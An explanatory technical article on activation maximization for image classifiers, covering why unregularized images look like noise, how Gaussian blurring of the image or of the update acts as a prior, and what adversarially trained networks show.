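# Activation maximization for convolutional networks: Gaussian blur, multifaceted visualization and random-weight priors

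## What is activation maximization, and why do its raw images look like noise?

Activation maximization is a technique for finding out what a trained image-recognition network responds to. A researcher picks one part of the network, such as a single artificial neuron, and uses a computer to search for an image that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. If the search works, the image gives some idea of what the part detects. Activation maximization is a form of feature visualization, the broader term for making such pictures.

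Activation maximization has a precedent in neuroscience. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) recounts how Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat in the 1950s while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for bars of light at a particular angle. In an artificial network, the experimenter can also calculate how each pixel affects a neuron's response, and so can build a picture that strongly activates the neuron from scratch instead of trying out existing ones.

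Plain activation maximization usually produces an image that looks like television static. Much of the literature on the technique is about fixing this, and the fixes are easier to judge if we know what goes wrong.

### The network and its gradient

A neural network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. A convolutional network is a type of neural network designed for images. It slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position. For example, a filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half gives a large value wherever the image has a vertical edge. A layer applies many filters in parallel, usually sets negative results to zero (called rectification), and passes the results to the next layer. That layer's filters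 combine edges into corners and textures, and filters in later layers combine these into parts of objects.

The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, studied a close copy of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Its fifth layer has 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 values, and each value is one neuron. Channel 151 responded to the faces of people, cats and lions, although the training data had no class for faces.

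The last layer produces a class score S_c for each class c. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, using P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k). Here, a "unit" is whatever the researcher chooses to maximize, whether a neuron, a whole channel or a class score before softmax.

Activation maximization also needs the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the input image. The network of Yosinski and colleagues takes images of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers in total. The gradient has one entry for each number, which gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that number rose slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients in training, computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network. Activation maximization then uses the gradient to change the image while keeping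 the weights fixed, the reverse of what happens in training.

### The objective and the search

In symbols, the problem is to find

x* = arg max_x [ a(x) − R(x) ],

where x is the image, a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit and R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural. Researchers call R a prior or regularizer, and use the same words for any other constraint that steers the search towards images resembling natural ones. The search itself is gradient ascent:

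1. Start from an image x₀, usually random noise or a uniform grey.
2. Run the network forwards on the current image x_t and read off a(x_t).
3. Run backpropagation to get the gradient of a with respect to the image.
4. Move the image a small step uphill: x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ ∂a/∂x_t − ε₂ ∂R/∂x_t, where ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes.
5. Repeat until the activation passes a threshold or the allotted steps run out.

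Yosinski and colleagues instead write step 4 as x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x), where η is the step size and r makes the image slightly more regular, for example by blurring it. This form is more general because r need not be the derivative of any penalty. In either form, the search reaches only a local maximum, which may depend on the starting image.

When the target is a class, the researcher can maximize either its score or the probability that softmax computes from the scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose the score because the search can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes. They also tried maximizing probabilities, but the images were less distinct. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also got better images from scores, but they mention another possible reason, which is that it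 is hard to optimize through softmax. However, an image that maximizes the score for "hartebeest" will probably activate the "impala" unit too, since the two antelopes look alike. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues therefore favour softmax for seeing what distinguishes one unit from its neighbours.

Activation maximization is closely related to inversion, which reconstructs an image from the activations it produced in a layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, treat the two as one problem with different loss functions. Both compute what they call a pre-image, an image for which the network's response has some desired property. Let Φ(x) be the list of activations in a layer. Inversion takes a photograph x₀, keeps only Φ₀ = Φ(x₀), and looks for an image that minimizes ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖². Activation maximization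 instead minimizes −⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ / Z, where Z is a scaling constant and Φ₀ is now a list of zeros with a single 1 at the chosen unit, so the inner product equals that unit's activation. Its images are much harder to grade than inversions because there is no original photograph to compare them with.

### Origins

Searches of this kind go back to early neural networks, but the name comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They wanted an alternative to looking up the training examples that activate a unit most, because it is unclear how many examples to keep and what exactly they have in common. They used non-convolutional networks and tiny images, which were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12. Instead of adding a penalty, they fixed the norm of the image, maximizing a(x) subject to ‖x‖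 = ρ, and rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the training examples.

Erhan and colleagues were surprised to find that, for most of the units they tried, nine random starting images led to roughly the same pattern, even in the third layer, where the activation is a complicated function of the input. Some patterns resembled fragments of digits, others corners or gratings. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, different starting images no longer led to the same pattern. They suspected that the method had worked only because small images are simple, though they expected convolutional networks to extend its range.

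Four years later Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs from which their network had learned 1,000 classes using 1.2 million examples. They maximized

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖₂²,

where I is the image and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This L2 penalty is the sum of the squared pixel values, so a few extreme values cost far more than many moderate ones. The search began at the zero image, which for this network corresponds to the average training photograph. The results contained discernible pieces of the class in question, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often with several aspects of the object jumbled together in one picture. The technique is still in use. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes it as promising for individual neurons and channels, while noting that vision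 transformers, a newer type of network that cuts the image into patches, are harder to interpret in this way.

### How the unconstrained search fails

Without a penalty, the loop raises the activation, often to a very high value. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows a run that maximizes the "bell pepper" score of an AlexNet variant. The network classifies the final image as a bell pepper, but a person sees fine-grained noise. Yosinski and colleagues list the recurring defects of such images as extreme pixel values, structured high-frequency patterns (brightness or colour that alternates over a few pixels) and copies of a common motif with no global structure.

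Extreme values are the easiest of these defects to explain. A network of rectifiers behaves like a linear function over short distances, and a linear function has no maximum, so the search can keep raising the contrast as long as the slope persists. The 2009 norm constraint and the 2013 L2 penalty both address this but do little about the other defects.

Repetition has more to do with how the classifier scores images. Shiny green skin is good evidence for a pepper, and more skin is more evidence. Arranging the pieces into one whole pepper would require coordinated changes across the image, which a pixel-by-pixel search can't easily make. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) tested whether repetition raises the network's confidence by taking synthetic images with many copies of one element and removing some of the copies by hand. In many cases confidence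 fell, but only slightly.

That paper is best known for producing images that networks classify with high confidence but people cannot recognize. Its main experiments used evolution instead of gradients. A program mutated images at random and kept those that scored highest for some class. On a network trained to read handwritten digits, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that looked nothing like digits but that the network assigned to a digit with 99.99% confidence. Fooling a network trained on ImageNet was harder. When the program mutated each pixel independently, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99% or more. When it used an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition, the median rose to 88.11% within 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on class probabilities and again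 reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognizable images. Adding an L2 penalty made these images more recognizable but slightly reduced the network's confidence.

Evolutionary search doesn't use the gradient, yet it also finds meaningless images that score highly, so such images exist regardless of the search method. On ImageNet, however, the ones evolution found most easily were regular patterns, and pixel noise was comparatively rare. Gradient ascent reliably ends up at noise, which suggests that something about the gradient contributes, although evolution is also a weaker search method in so many dimensions.

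Nguyen and colleagues attribute such images to the task that the network learned. A classifier is a discriminative model, so it learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, which only requires drawing boundaries between classes. It does not learn p(x), how likely an image is to occur. In a space with so many dimensions, the region classified as "lion" can be vastly larger than the part of it that photographs of lions occupy, and an image in that region far from the boundaries gets high confidence however strange it looks. Mahendran and Vedaldi make the same point when they call such networks "unspecified" outside the domain of natural images.

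A simple calculation, based on an argument by Ian Goodfellow and others, shows why small changes to an image can raise a unit's activation so much. Near some images, the activation may be roughly linear, w·x plus a constant. If every pixel value then moves by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the activation rises by ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Each change is too small to see, but the sum has 154,587 terms, so the total rise can be large.

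Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of image space this region fills. To sample from it, they started from random noise and ran gradient ascent until the network assigned the image to a chosen class with high confidence, by default above 90%. They then computed the participation ratio of the samples, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along a single line, and equals the number of pixel values if the variation is the same in every direction. For a standard ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, it exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with around 20 for photographs of one class.

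Much of the samples' spread comes from the random images they started from, so this figure may reflect how little the ascent had to change those images more than the full shape of the set. That is still a problem for activation maximization. A small correction to almost any patch of static brings the network's output to near certainty, and nothing then drives the search further toward an image that looks like a photograph.

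### Why the noise is fine-grained

The network confidently classifies many nonsense images, but that alone does not explain why the search adds fine detail. In a supplement to their 2015 paper, Yosinski and colleagues propose an explanation based on the gradient and the statistics of photographs. Photographs contain much more energy at low spatial frequencies than at high ones, so first-layer filters for broad edges are far more active than filters for fine stripes. Across the ImageNet validation images and four separately trained networks, the five edge filters of lowest frequency had an average activation of 90, about 17 times the 5.4 average for the five of highest frequency.

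When a second-layer unit combines both kinds of signal, the fine filters need larger connection weights to have a comparable effect on it. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights on its way back to the pixels, so the gradient contains a disproportionate amount of fine detail, and every step of the search adds more of it. Yosinski and colleagues report measuring the gap in activations but not the larger weights, which they infer, and they call the whole hypothesis tentative. It also assumes that a filter's average activation is representative of the distribution of its activations, which held in most of the cases they looked at.

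Olah and colleagues instead see the network's architecture as an important part of the explanation. Most convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through, either by strided convolution, in which the filter jumps several pixels at a time, or by pooling, which summarizes each small window of values by one number. Both leave a pattern in the gradient. If a filter is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel along a row lies under two positions of the filter, and the pixels in between lie under only one. In two dimensions, a pixel lies under four, two or one. Backpropagation sums the contributions from all positions, so the size of the gradient varies from pixel to pixel in a regular checkerboard. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window, passes the gradient only to the pixel that supplied that value. Olah and colleagues also write that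 they do not fully understand why the high-frequency patterns form.

### What adversarially trained networks show

Architecture and the statistics of photographs do not fully explain the noise, because two networks of the same design trained on the same photographs do not produce the same noise if one of them has had adversarial training.

The background is the adversarial example, a photograph with a change too small to notice that makes a network give the wrong label, such as "ostrich" for a school bus. Activation maximization that starts from a photograph instead of noise easily produces one. Adversarial training is a defence. In place of the usual average loss, it minimizes

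E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(x + δ, y) ],

where L is the classification loss, x a training photograph and y its label. For each photograph an inner search finds the small perturbation δ that does the most damage, and the training step then adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed version correctly. Nguyen and colleagues had tried something cruder in 2014, when they retrained networks with their fooling images as an extra class. On handwritten digits, evolution found new fooling images just as easily after 15 rounds of this. On ImageNet one round lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, apparently because the network had learned to spot the style of the evolved images.

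Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. They maximized the activation of single neurons in the layer just before the class scores, starting from noise or arbitrary photographs and using no regularizer. The standard network's images tended to look meaningless or stay close to the starting image. The adversarially trained network's images showed recognizable features, and a given neuron produced the same feature from different starting images. These features also appeared in the test photographs that activated the neuron most strongly. Recognizability is judged by eye, but the difference does not seem subtle. Even with jitter and rotation as regularizers, images from a standard VGG16 network were less clear than the unregularized images from the robust network.

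A newer experiment keeps even more constant by comparing the same networks before and after fine-tuning. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and captions into a common space, where a picture and its description lie close together. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing CLIP image networks against perturbations of at most 4/255 of the pixel range. To test the networks, they started from a noisy grey image and maximized its similarity to a line of text. Before fine-tuning, this produced mainly noise, but afterwards it produced clearly recognizable subjects, including famous paintings and public figures. Inversion improved in the same way. Images from a robust vision transformer still often showed a grid of squares, probably from the patches into which that network divides its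 input.

Strides and pooling alone therefore cannot produce the noise, because the standard and the robust ResNet-50 share them. The hypothesis about first-layer filters is harder to assess, because adversarial training changes the weights and might well shrink the ones that, on this hypothesis, carry too much fine detail into the gradient.

Adversarial training changes how much the training objective constrains the gradient. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter the input gradients of a standard classifier arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Ordinary training therefore does not determine the gradients that activation maximization follows. In adversarial training, the gradient affects the loss because the inner search uses it to find the perturbation.

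Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, analyse the effect mathematically in two-layer networks. They show that, as the data and the network grow and the permitted perturbation shrinks, an objective closely related to adversarial training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that balances low complexity against a small average gradient. When perturbations are limited by the change to each pixel, the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. In the linear case this is ‖w‖₁, the same quantity that made the tiny coordinated changes above so effective. Penalizing it makes it harder for such changes to produce a high activation, and also favours gradients in which most entries are near zero. The theorem covers two-layer networks and gradients averaged over the data distribution,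 so it suggests a plausible mechanism for deep networks but does not prove that a search starting from noise will end in a readable image.

Robustness at the levels achieved so far does not guarantee recognizable images. Salvatore and colleagues used gradient ascent to generate images from noise with 18 networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. A network that still classified 43% of test images correctly under attack produced no recognizable images. One that classified 71% correctly under attack produced a recognizable horse, dog and deer, the classes whose confident images spanned the fewest dimensions. These results are less encouraging than those of Engstrom and colleagues. The difference may be partly due to procedure, since Salvatore and colleagues stopped each ascent as soon as the network reached high confidence, while Engstrom and colleagues went on maximizing.

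Adversarial training is of limited help to someone who wants to understand an existing standard network. It produces a different network, usually a somewhat less accurate one, and the readable images show that network's features. If the original weights are kept, the constraint has to come from the search, and Engstrom and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to separate what the model contributed to the image from what the prior did.

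## How does Gaussian blurring make the images readable?

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve whose width σ, measured in pixels, sets how far the averaging reaches. A broad patch of colour barely changes, because its pixels resemble their neighbours. Stripes one or two pixels wide nearly disappear, because each average includes about as many light pixels as dark ones. The raw gradient of a standard network contains far too much fine detail, and blurring the image at regular intervals during the search removes most of this noise while keeping most of the broad shapes.

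A researcher can blur the whole image after each step, or blur only the gradient before adding it to the image. The two look almost the same in code, and several papers have confused them, but they produce different images.

### Four ways to regularize the image

In their 2015 paper, Yosinski and colleagues used blurring as one of four operators. Each operator is a choice of the map r in the update rule x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x) and targets a different defect.

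Decay sets r(x) = (1 − θ)x, where θ is a small number. This shrinks every pixel value towards zero, as the L2 penalty does. The blur operator sets r(x) = G_σ * x, where G_σ is a Gaussian of width σ and the asterisk stands for convolution, the sliding weighted average. Blurring takes more computation than the other operators, so an additional setting controls the number of steps between blurs.

The other two operators set unimportant pixels exactly to zero. After decay and blur, the image is smooth and has moderate contrast, but patterns still cover all of it because almost every pixel can raise the activation a little. Clipping by norm removes faint pixels by computing the length of each pixel's colour vector, √(R² + G² + B²), and zeroing every pixel whose length is below a chosen percentile.

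Clipping by contribution removes pixels that contribute little to the unit's activation, however bright they are. Zeroing each pixel in turn and rerunning the network would measure its contribution directly, but would take 51,529 runs for a single image. Yosinski and colleagues instead multiply each pixel value by its gradient, add the products over the three colours and take the absolute value. This estimates the same change by treating the activation as linear. Taking the absolute value keeps pixels that strongly reduce the activation, because gradient ascent already changes them and zeroing them would be too large a change for a linear estimate.

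Each operator helped somewhat on its own. Too much decay made the search fail, and too much clipping of either kind made the images harder to read. To find settings that worked together, Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations, looked at the resulting images and kept four that complemented each other.

| Decay per step | Blur width (pixels) | Steps between blurs | Pixels clipped by norm | Pixels clipped by contribution |
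|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | lowest 50% | none |
| 0.3 | no blur | – | lowest 20% | none |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 4 | none | none |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | none | lowest 90% |

They preferred the third combination and used it for most of their published pictures. It is effectively blurring alone, because its decay of 0.0001 takes only about 1% off the image's contrast over 100 steps. The 25 blurs in those steps take 38% off any wave already in the image that repeats every 32 pixels, and wipe out any that repeats every 4 pixels.

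The second combination uses no blur, but it also produced a recognizable gorilla, with finer and busier patterns. Strong decay with some clipping can therefore partly replace blurring. Yosinski and colleagues thought they often learned more from looking at all four styles together than from the best one alone.

They report that one can guess a unit's class from a set of these images in nearly every case, but this is their own impression, not the result of a test with other viewers. They hand-picked the examples in their main figures, although a supplement shows one image for every channel in all five convolutional layers.

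Some of the images contain more organization than a blur could supply. The structure in the beetle images, for instance, spans more than 100 pixels. A blur only averages neighbouring pixels and contains no information about beetles, so the arrangement of the parts probably comes from the network. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that earlier images may have been unreadable because the priors were too weak. They think a classifier's weights encode, to some extent, that a jaguar has four legs, even though the classifier could in principle recognize the animal by its spots alone.

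### What did Øygard blur?

Audun Øygard published images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in the summer of 2015. He made them with GoogLeNet, a deeper network than AlexNet, by adapting Google's DeepDream code. His repository page, *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe*, links to the full set. In *Class visualization with bilateral filters*, Mike Tyka credits Øygard and Kyle McDonald as among the first to use filters such as Gaussian blur to regularize images of single classes.

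Later papers disagree about whether Øygard blurred the gradient or the image. The timeline in *Feature Visualization* credits him with introducing gradient blurring, while *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Baust, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) classes his method as image blurring. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues cites a single work for both kinds of blurring, and describes it as enlarging the image in stages while using several output layers in turn, as Øygard did.

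His code settles the question. The notebook *deepdraw mixing classes* contains the program behind his post *Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015). Each step of the search runs as follows:

1. Cut a square of 224 by 224 pixels from the picture, at a random position near the place where the object should appear.
2. Run the network forwards, then backwards from the class score, to get the gradient.
3. Divide the gradient by its mean absolute value, multiply by the step size and add the result to the square.
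4. Clip pixel values that fall outside the valid range.
5. Blur each colour channel of the square and paste the square back into the picture.

The method is image blurring because it adds the unblurred gradient to the image and then blurs the whole image. Øygard's account in *Peeking inside Convnets* is consistent with this. He writes that he used much the same technique as for his class images, blurring between iterations with a gradually shrinking width, and he describes the blur as equivalent to a smoothness prior.

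The two papers also disagree about the 2014 fooling-image experiments, some of which blurred the image slightly after every gradient step. *Feature Visualization* correctly lists these as blurring the image, while Baust and colleagues list them as blurring the update.

Øygard's pictures were readable enough that he could combine two classes in one image by targeting them at neighbouring positions. The results resembled a gorilla playing a French horn, a gibbon dressed in a poncho, and foxes beneath an erupting volcano. He notes in *Drawing with GoogLeNet* that these were the best of a number of attempts, and that mixing two animals into one creature mostly failed.

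The same procedure also worked on single units inside a network. In the last of VGG-S's five convolutional layers, Øygard found units for pitched roofs, ship masts and brass instruments. By his count, about 50 of the 512 units detected something to do with dogs, and only one clearly detected cats. The photographs that most strongly activated one dog unit left it unclear which feature the unit detected, but the synthetic image narrowed this down by showing little except the pattern on the muzzle. He could not interpret some other synthetic images until he looked at the photographs, which showed that the units responded to grids or out-of-focus backgrounds.

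Deeper networks gave worse results. GoogLeNet's images were more detailed but looked unreal, with a plausible centre and random detail towards the edges. Images from the 16-layer VGG-16 were much harder to interpret. In *Peeking inside Convnets*, Øygard suggests that each layer discards information such as pose and lighting, which a search running backwards through the layers has to fill in. Guesses at different layers may conflict, and the conflicts would add up with depth. He did not test this hypothesis.

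### Why image blurring acts as a penalty

Baust and colleagues put the two kinds of blurring into a common notation. Let u be the image, τ the step size, and D a quantity to minimize, which for activation maximization is the negative of the unit's activation. The two schemes are:

image blurring: u ← G_σ * (u − τ∇D)

update blurring: u ← u − τ G_σ * ∇D

The first scheme is called elastic and the second fluid. The names come from image registration, which deforms one picture, often a medical scan, until it lines up with another.

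According to Baust and colleagues, image blurring is equivalent to adding the penalty

R(u) = ∫ ‖∇u‖² dx.

Here ∇u is the rate at which brightness changes across the picture, whereas ∇D is the gradient from backpropagation. The penalty is large for pictures with many steep changes in brightness. A short derivation shows that the equivalence is only approximate and gives the weight of the penalty.

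Imagine that brightness is temperature on a metal plate. Heat spreads according to ∂u/∂s = Δu, where s is time and Δu, the Laplacian, is positive wherever a point is colder than its surroundings. After time s, the temperature equals the original pattern blurred by a Gaussian of variance 2s. A blur of width σ, whose variance is σ², is therefore the same as letting heat flow for time σ²/2. When σ is small,

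G_σ * u ≈ u + (σ²/2) Δu.

Now compare this with ordinary gradient descent on D + λR, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The derivative of R with respect to the image is −2Δu, so one step is

u ← u − τ∇D + 2τλ Δu.

The two expressions match if 2τλ = σ²/2, which gives

λ = σ²/(4τ).

The penalty's weight has the step size in its denominator, so halving the step size without changing the blur doubles that weight relative to the activation. The blur width alone is therefore not enough to determine how strong the prior was. Code that rescales every gradient to a fixed size, as Øygard's does, changes the effective τ during the search, which also changes the penalty's weight.

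The approximation works for broad structure and fails for fine structure. To see this, treat the picture as a sum of waves. A blur of width σ multiplies a wave that repeats every P pixels by

h = exp(−2π²σ²/P²),

and leaves its position unchanged. Let v be the amplitude of one wave in the picture and g the amplitude of the same wave in the gradient of the activation. The search comes to rest when each blur removes exactly what each step adds, which means h(v + τg) = v, or g = (1/h − 1)v/τ. The same condition describes a maximum of the activation minus (1/h − 1)v²/(2τ), summed over all waves. Image blurring therefore penalizes the squared amplitude of every wave, more heavily the finer the wave. This makes precise a remark in *Feature Visualization* that blurring is equivalent to an L2 penalty scaled by frequency.

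With σ = 1, this penalty differs from the squared-slope penalty by about 1% at a period of 32 pixels. It is twice as large as the squared-slope penalty at a period of 4 pixels, and it rises steeply at shorter periods. The difference is an advantage in practice. An explicit gradient step on the squared-slope penalty with σ = 1 would multiply a single-pixel checkerboard by −3, so the checkerboard would change sign and triple in amplitude at every step. A blur can only shrink it, which is why Baust and colleagues call blurring a numerically stable way to apply the penalty.

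### How repeated blurs add up

The two schemes differ in how often each gradient passes through the filter. Write g₁, g₂, … for the successive gradients of D. After n steps of update blurring,

u_n = u₀ − τ G_σ * (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_n),

so every gradient gets one blur. In image blurring, a gradient gets a blur in the step that adds it and another in every later step. Baust and colleagues write n successive blurs as a single blur of width nσ, and a footnote adds that the rule is exact for continuous images and only approximate for pixels. The rule is wrong in both cases. When one Gaussian blur follows another, their variances add and their widths do not, so two blurs of width σ equal one of width σ√2, and n of them equal one of width σ√n. The correct expression is

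u_n = G_{σ√n} * u₀ − τ Σ_i G_{σ√(n−i+1)} * g_i,

with i running from 1 to n. On a pixel grid it holds closely unless σ is well under half a pixel.

With the correction, the image retains what the search has added for longer. With σ = 1, a wave that repeats every 32 pixels loses half its amplitude after 36 blurs. Under the paper's shorthand, this would take only 6 blurs, and broad shapes would fade almost as fast as the search could build them. The paper is still right that image blurring smooths old contributions more and more, while update blurring smooths each of them once.

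Yosinski and colleagues preferred one blur of width 1.0 every four steps. This does about the same as a blur of width 0.5 at every step, because variances add and 4 × 0.5² = 1. They relied on this kind of equivalence to save computation, assuming that the image changes only slightly between blurs.

### A worked example

Suppose the search starts from a blank image and takes 100 steps of size 1 with σ = 1. Suppose also that the gradient is the same at every step and contains two waves of amplitude 1, a fine one that repeats every 4 pixels and a coarse one that repeats every 32. A single blur multiplies the fine wave by 0.29 and the coarse wave by 0.98.

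Under update blurring, each step adds h to a wave, so the total is 100h. Under image blurring, the latest contribution has had one blur, the one before it two, and so on, which gives

h + h² + … + h¹⁰⁰ = h(1 − h¹⁰⁰)/(1 − h).

| Scheme | Fine wave (period 4) | Coarse wave (period 32) | Coarse relative to fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Update blurring | 29 | 98 | 3.4 |
| Image blurring | 0.41 | 44 | 107 |

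Blurring the update slows the fine wave's growth, so it would take 344 steps to reach the amplitude it reaches in 100 steps without blur. Blurring the image limits each wave's amplitude. The fine wave reaches its limit of 0.41 within a few steps and grows no further, while the coarse wave is still growing towards a limit of 51.

Raw gradients contain much more fine detail than coarse, so a more realistic example would make the fine wave in the gradient ten times as strong as the coarse one. Update blurring then ends with an amplitude of 291 for the fine wave and 98 for the coarse wave, so fine texture dominates the picture. Image blurring ends with 4.1 for the fine wave and 44 for the coarse wave, so broad shapes dominate, with some texture on top.

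A real gradient changes as the picture changes, and fine noise that reverses from one step to the next largely cancels out under update blurring too. The two schemes therefore differ most on fine patterns that recur in the gradient at every step. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah and colleagues, likewise notes that blurring the gradient resists high frequencies but still lets them form when the gradient consistently pushes towards them.

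For this reason they doubt that update blurring is a regularizer. They describe it as preconditioning, which means changing how fast the search moves in different directions without changing the objective. The formulas support this. A Gaussian blur shrinks every wave but removes none completely, so the blurred gradient is zero only where the raw gradient is zero, and the search can stop at the same images as it could without the blur. It may still reach a different one of them, because the blur changes the route. Baust and colleagues prefer to call this implicit regularization. A researcher who uses update blurring alone is relying partly on stopping early, since extra steps allow the fine patterns to catch up.

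The order of the gradient step and the blur also matters. Yosinski and colleagues take the gradient step and then blur, as does Øygard. The general update formula in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues applies the regularizing map to the old image and then adds the raw gradient, which leaves the last gradient step unblurred. In the first example, this raises the fine wave from 0.41 to 1.41 and barely affects the coarse one. Blurring only every fourth step has a similar effect. With the width still at 1, the fine wave would swing between 1.6 just after a blur and 5.6 just before the next, so the image would contain several steps of raw gradient if the search stopped just before a blur. Blurring the image once more before displaying it fixes both problems.

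### What the two schemes produce on real networks

Baust and colleagues compared the schemes on VGG19, a 19-layer network, by maximizing the score for "king crab". They took 160 steps with an 11-by-11-pixel filter and randomly shifted the image by up to two pixels. Blurring the update produced only fine detail, while blurring the image, or both the image and the update, produced coarse and fine detail. This agrees with the example in which the gradient contains mostly fine detail.

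The coarse structure in these pictures also included people in the background holding the crab, as many of the ImageNet training photographs for that class do. Update blurring produced no structure at that scale, so its picture did not reveal that the class score might depend partly on people.

Baust and colleagues repeated the comparison with the "daisy" class on VGG19 and two newer networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, replacing the Gaussian with a Sobolev filter, which smooths less. Image blurring again produced a wider range of scales on all three networks. Adding random shifts and working at several image sizes did not improve the pictures significantly. They suggest this may be because repeated blurring already regularizes so strongly. The two newer networks gave slightly less crisp and natural images, which matches Øygard's experience that deeper networks are harder to visualize.

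All of these comparisons rely on looking at a few pictures. The paper's one numerical test concerns inversion, again with Sobolev filters. Baust and colleagues took one photograph from each of the 1,000 classes, reconstructed it from a deep layer of one network and classified the reconstruction with another. DenseNet121 correctly classified 43.5% of the reconstructions from VGG19 when only the update had been filtered, and 13.8% when the image had been filtered too. With the two networks swapped, the figures were 4.5% and 10.4%, respectively.

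Filtering the image therefore hurt on one network and helped on the other, which is a reason not to assume that the smoother picture preserves more of what the network encodes. The test doesn't show which kind of blurring is better for human viewers, because it measures what a second network can recognize, and fine texture that means little to a person may help a classifier.

Blurring has also been useful outside photograph classifiers. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, studied networks that steer simulated robot arms towards a target using 64 by 64 pixel camera images. The networks learned by trial and error from a reward for reaching the target, rather than by learning object classes. To see what the convolutional filters responded to, Dai and colleagues tried several simple regularizers and found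 that the best combination was a Gaussian blur with random scaling and shifts of the image.

Each search started from random noise and ran for 20 steps. In each step, Dai and colleagues scaled, shifted and blurred the image, in that order, then moved it a fixed distance along the gradient and clipped it to the valid range. Some high-frequency patterns remained, which they attribute to strided convolutions. The procedure may also have contributed, because it blurs the image before each gradient step and so never blurs the result of the last one. With the blur width and constant gradient of the worked example, that last step would supply about 70% of the fine wave in the final image. They chose the combination of blur and random transformations by eye and did not separate their effects.

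### The cost in lost edges

A blur weakens real edges as well as noise, because both consist partly of fine waves. The squared-slope penalty shows how strongly the blur works against edges. Suppose brightness rises by 1 over a distance of w pixels. The slope is 1/w, its square is 1/w², and the sum over w pixels is 1/w. The penalty for an edge one pixel wide is therefore ten times that for a ramp ten pixels wide, although both separate the same light and dark regions. A search under this penalty will produce the ramp unless the sharp edge raises the activation enough to outweigh the difference. Total variation, which adds up the slopes without squaring them, gives both the same penalty.

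Baust and colleagues warn that Gaussian filtering can oversmooth, and Olah and colleagues note in *Feature Visualization* that it discourages legitimate edges as well as noise. Tyka tried bilateral filters, which average only over neighbouring pixels of similar colour, because they remove noise but preserve edges.

This loss of fine detail also limits what a viewer can conclude from a blurred image. If a unit responds to fine stripes or the texture of fur, repeated blurring may leave little of either in the picture, so missing texture is only weak evidence that the unit ignores it. For example, Øygard visualized a VGG-S unit that seemed to detect collars, and the image showed a clear collar beneath a flesh-coloured blob where the face should have been. In *Peeking inside Convnets*, he suggests that the network may never have learned the details of faces, because it did not need them or lacked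 the capacity, or that the blob may be an artefact of the visualization. A viewer cannot tell from the image alone which explanation is correct.

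## What has replaced a fixed Gaussian blur?

A fixed blur suppresses noise but also blurs edges, and its strength depends on the step size, so it is hard to tune. Some replacements keep the filter but change its width or shape. Others penalize noise directly, or adjust the image's frequency components instead of its pixels.

### A shrinking blur with jitter

The smallest change is to start with a wide blur and narrow it as the search goes on, as Øygard did in 2015. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, compared this with total variation, an edge-preserving penalty that they considered part of the best earlier method. Judging by eye, they found that a shrinking blur worked just as well on a variant of AlexNet, provided they also shifted the image randomly between steps.

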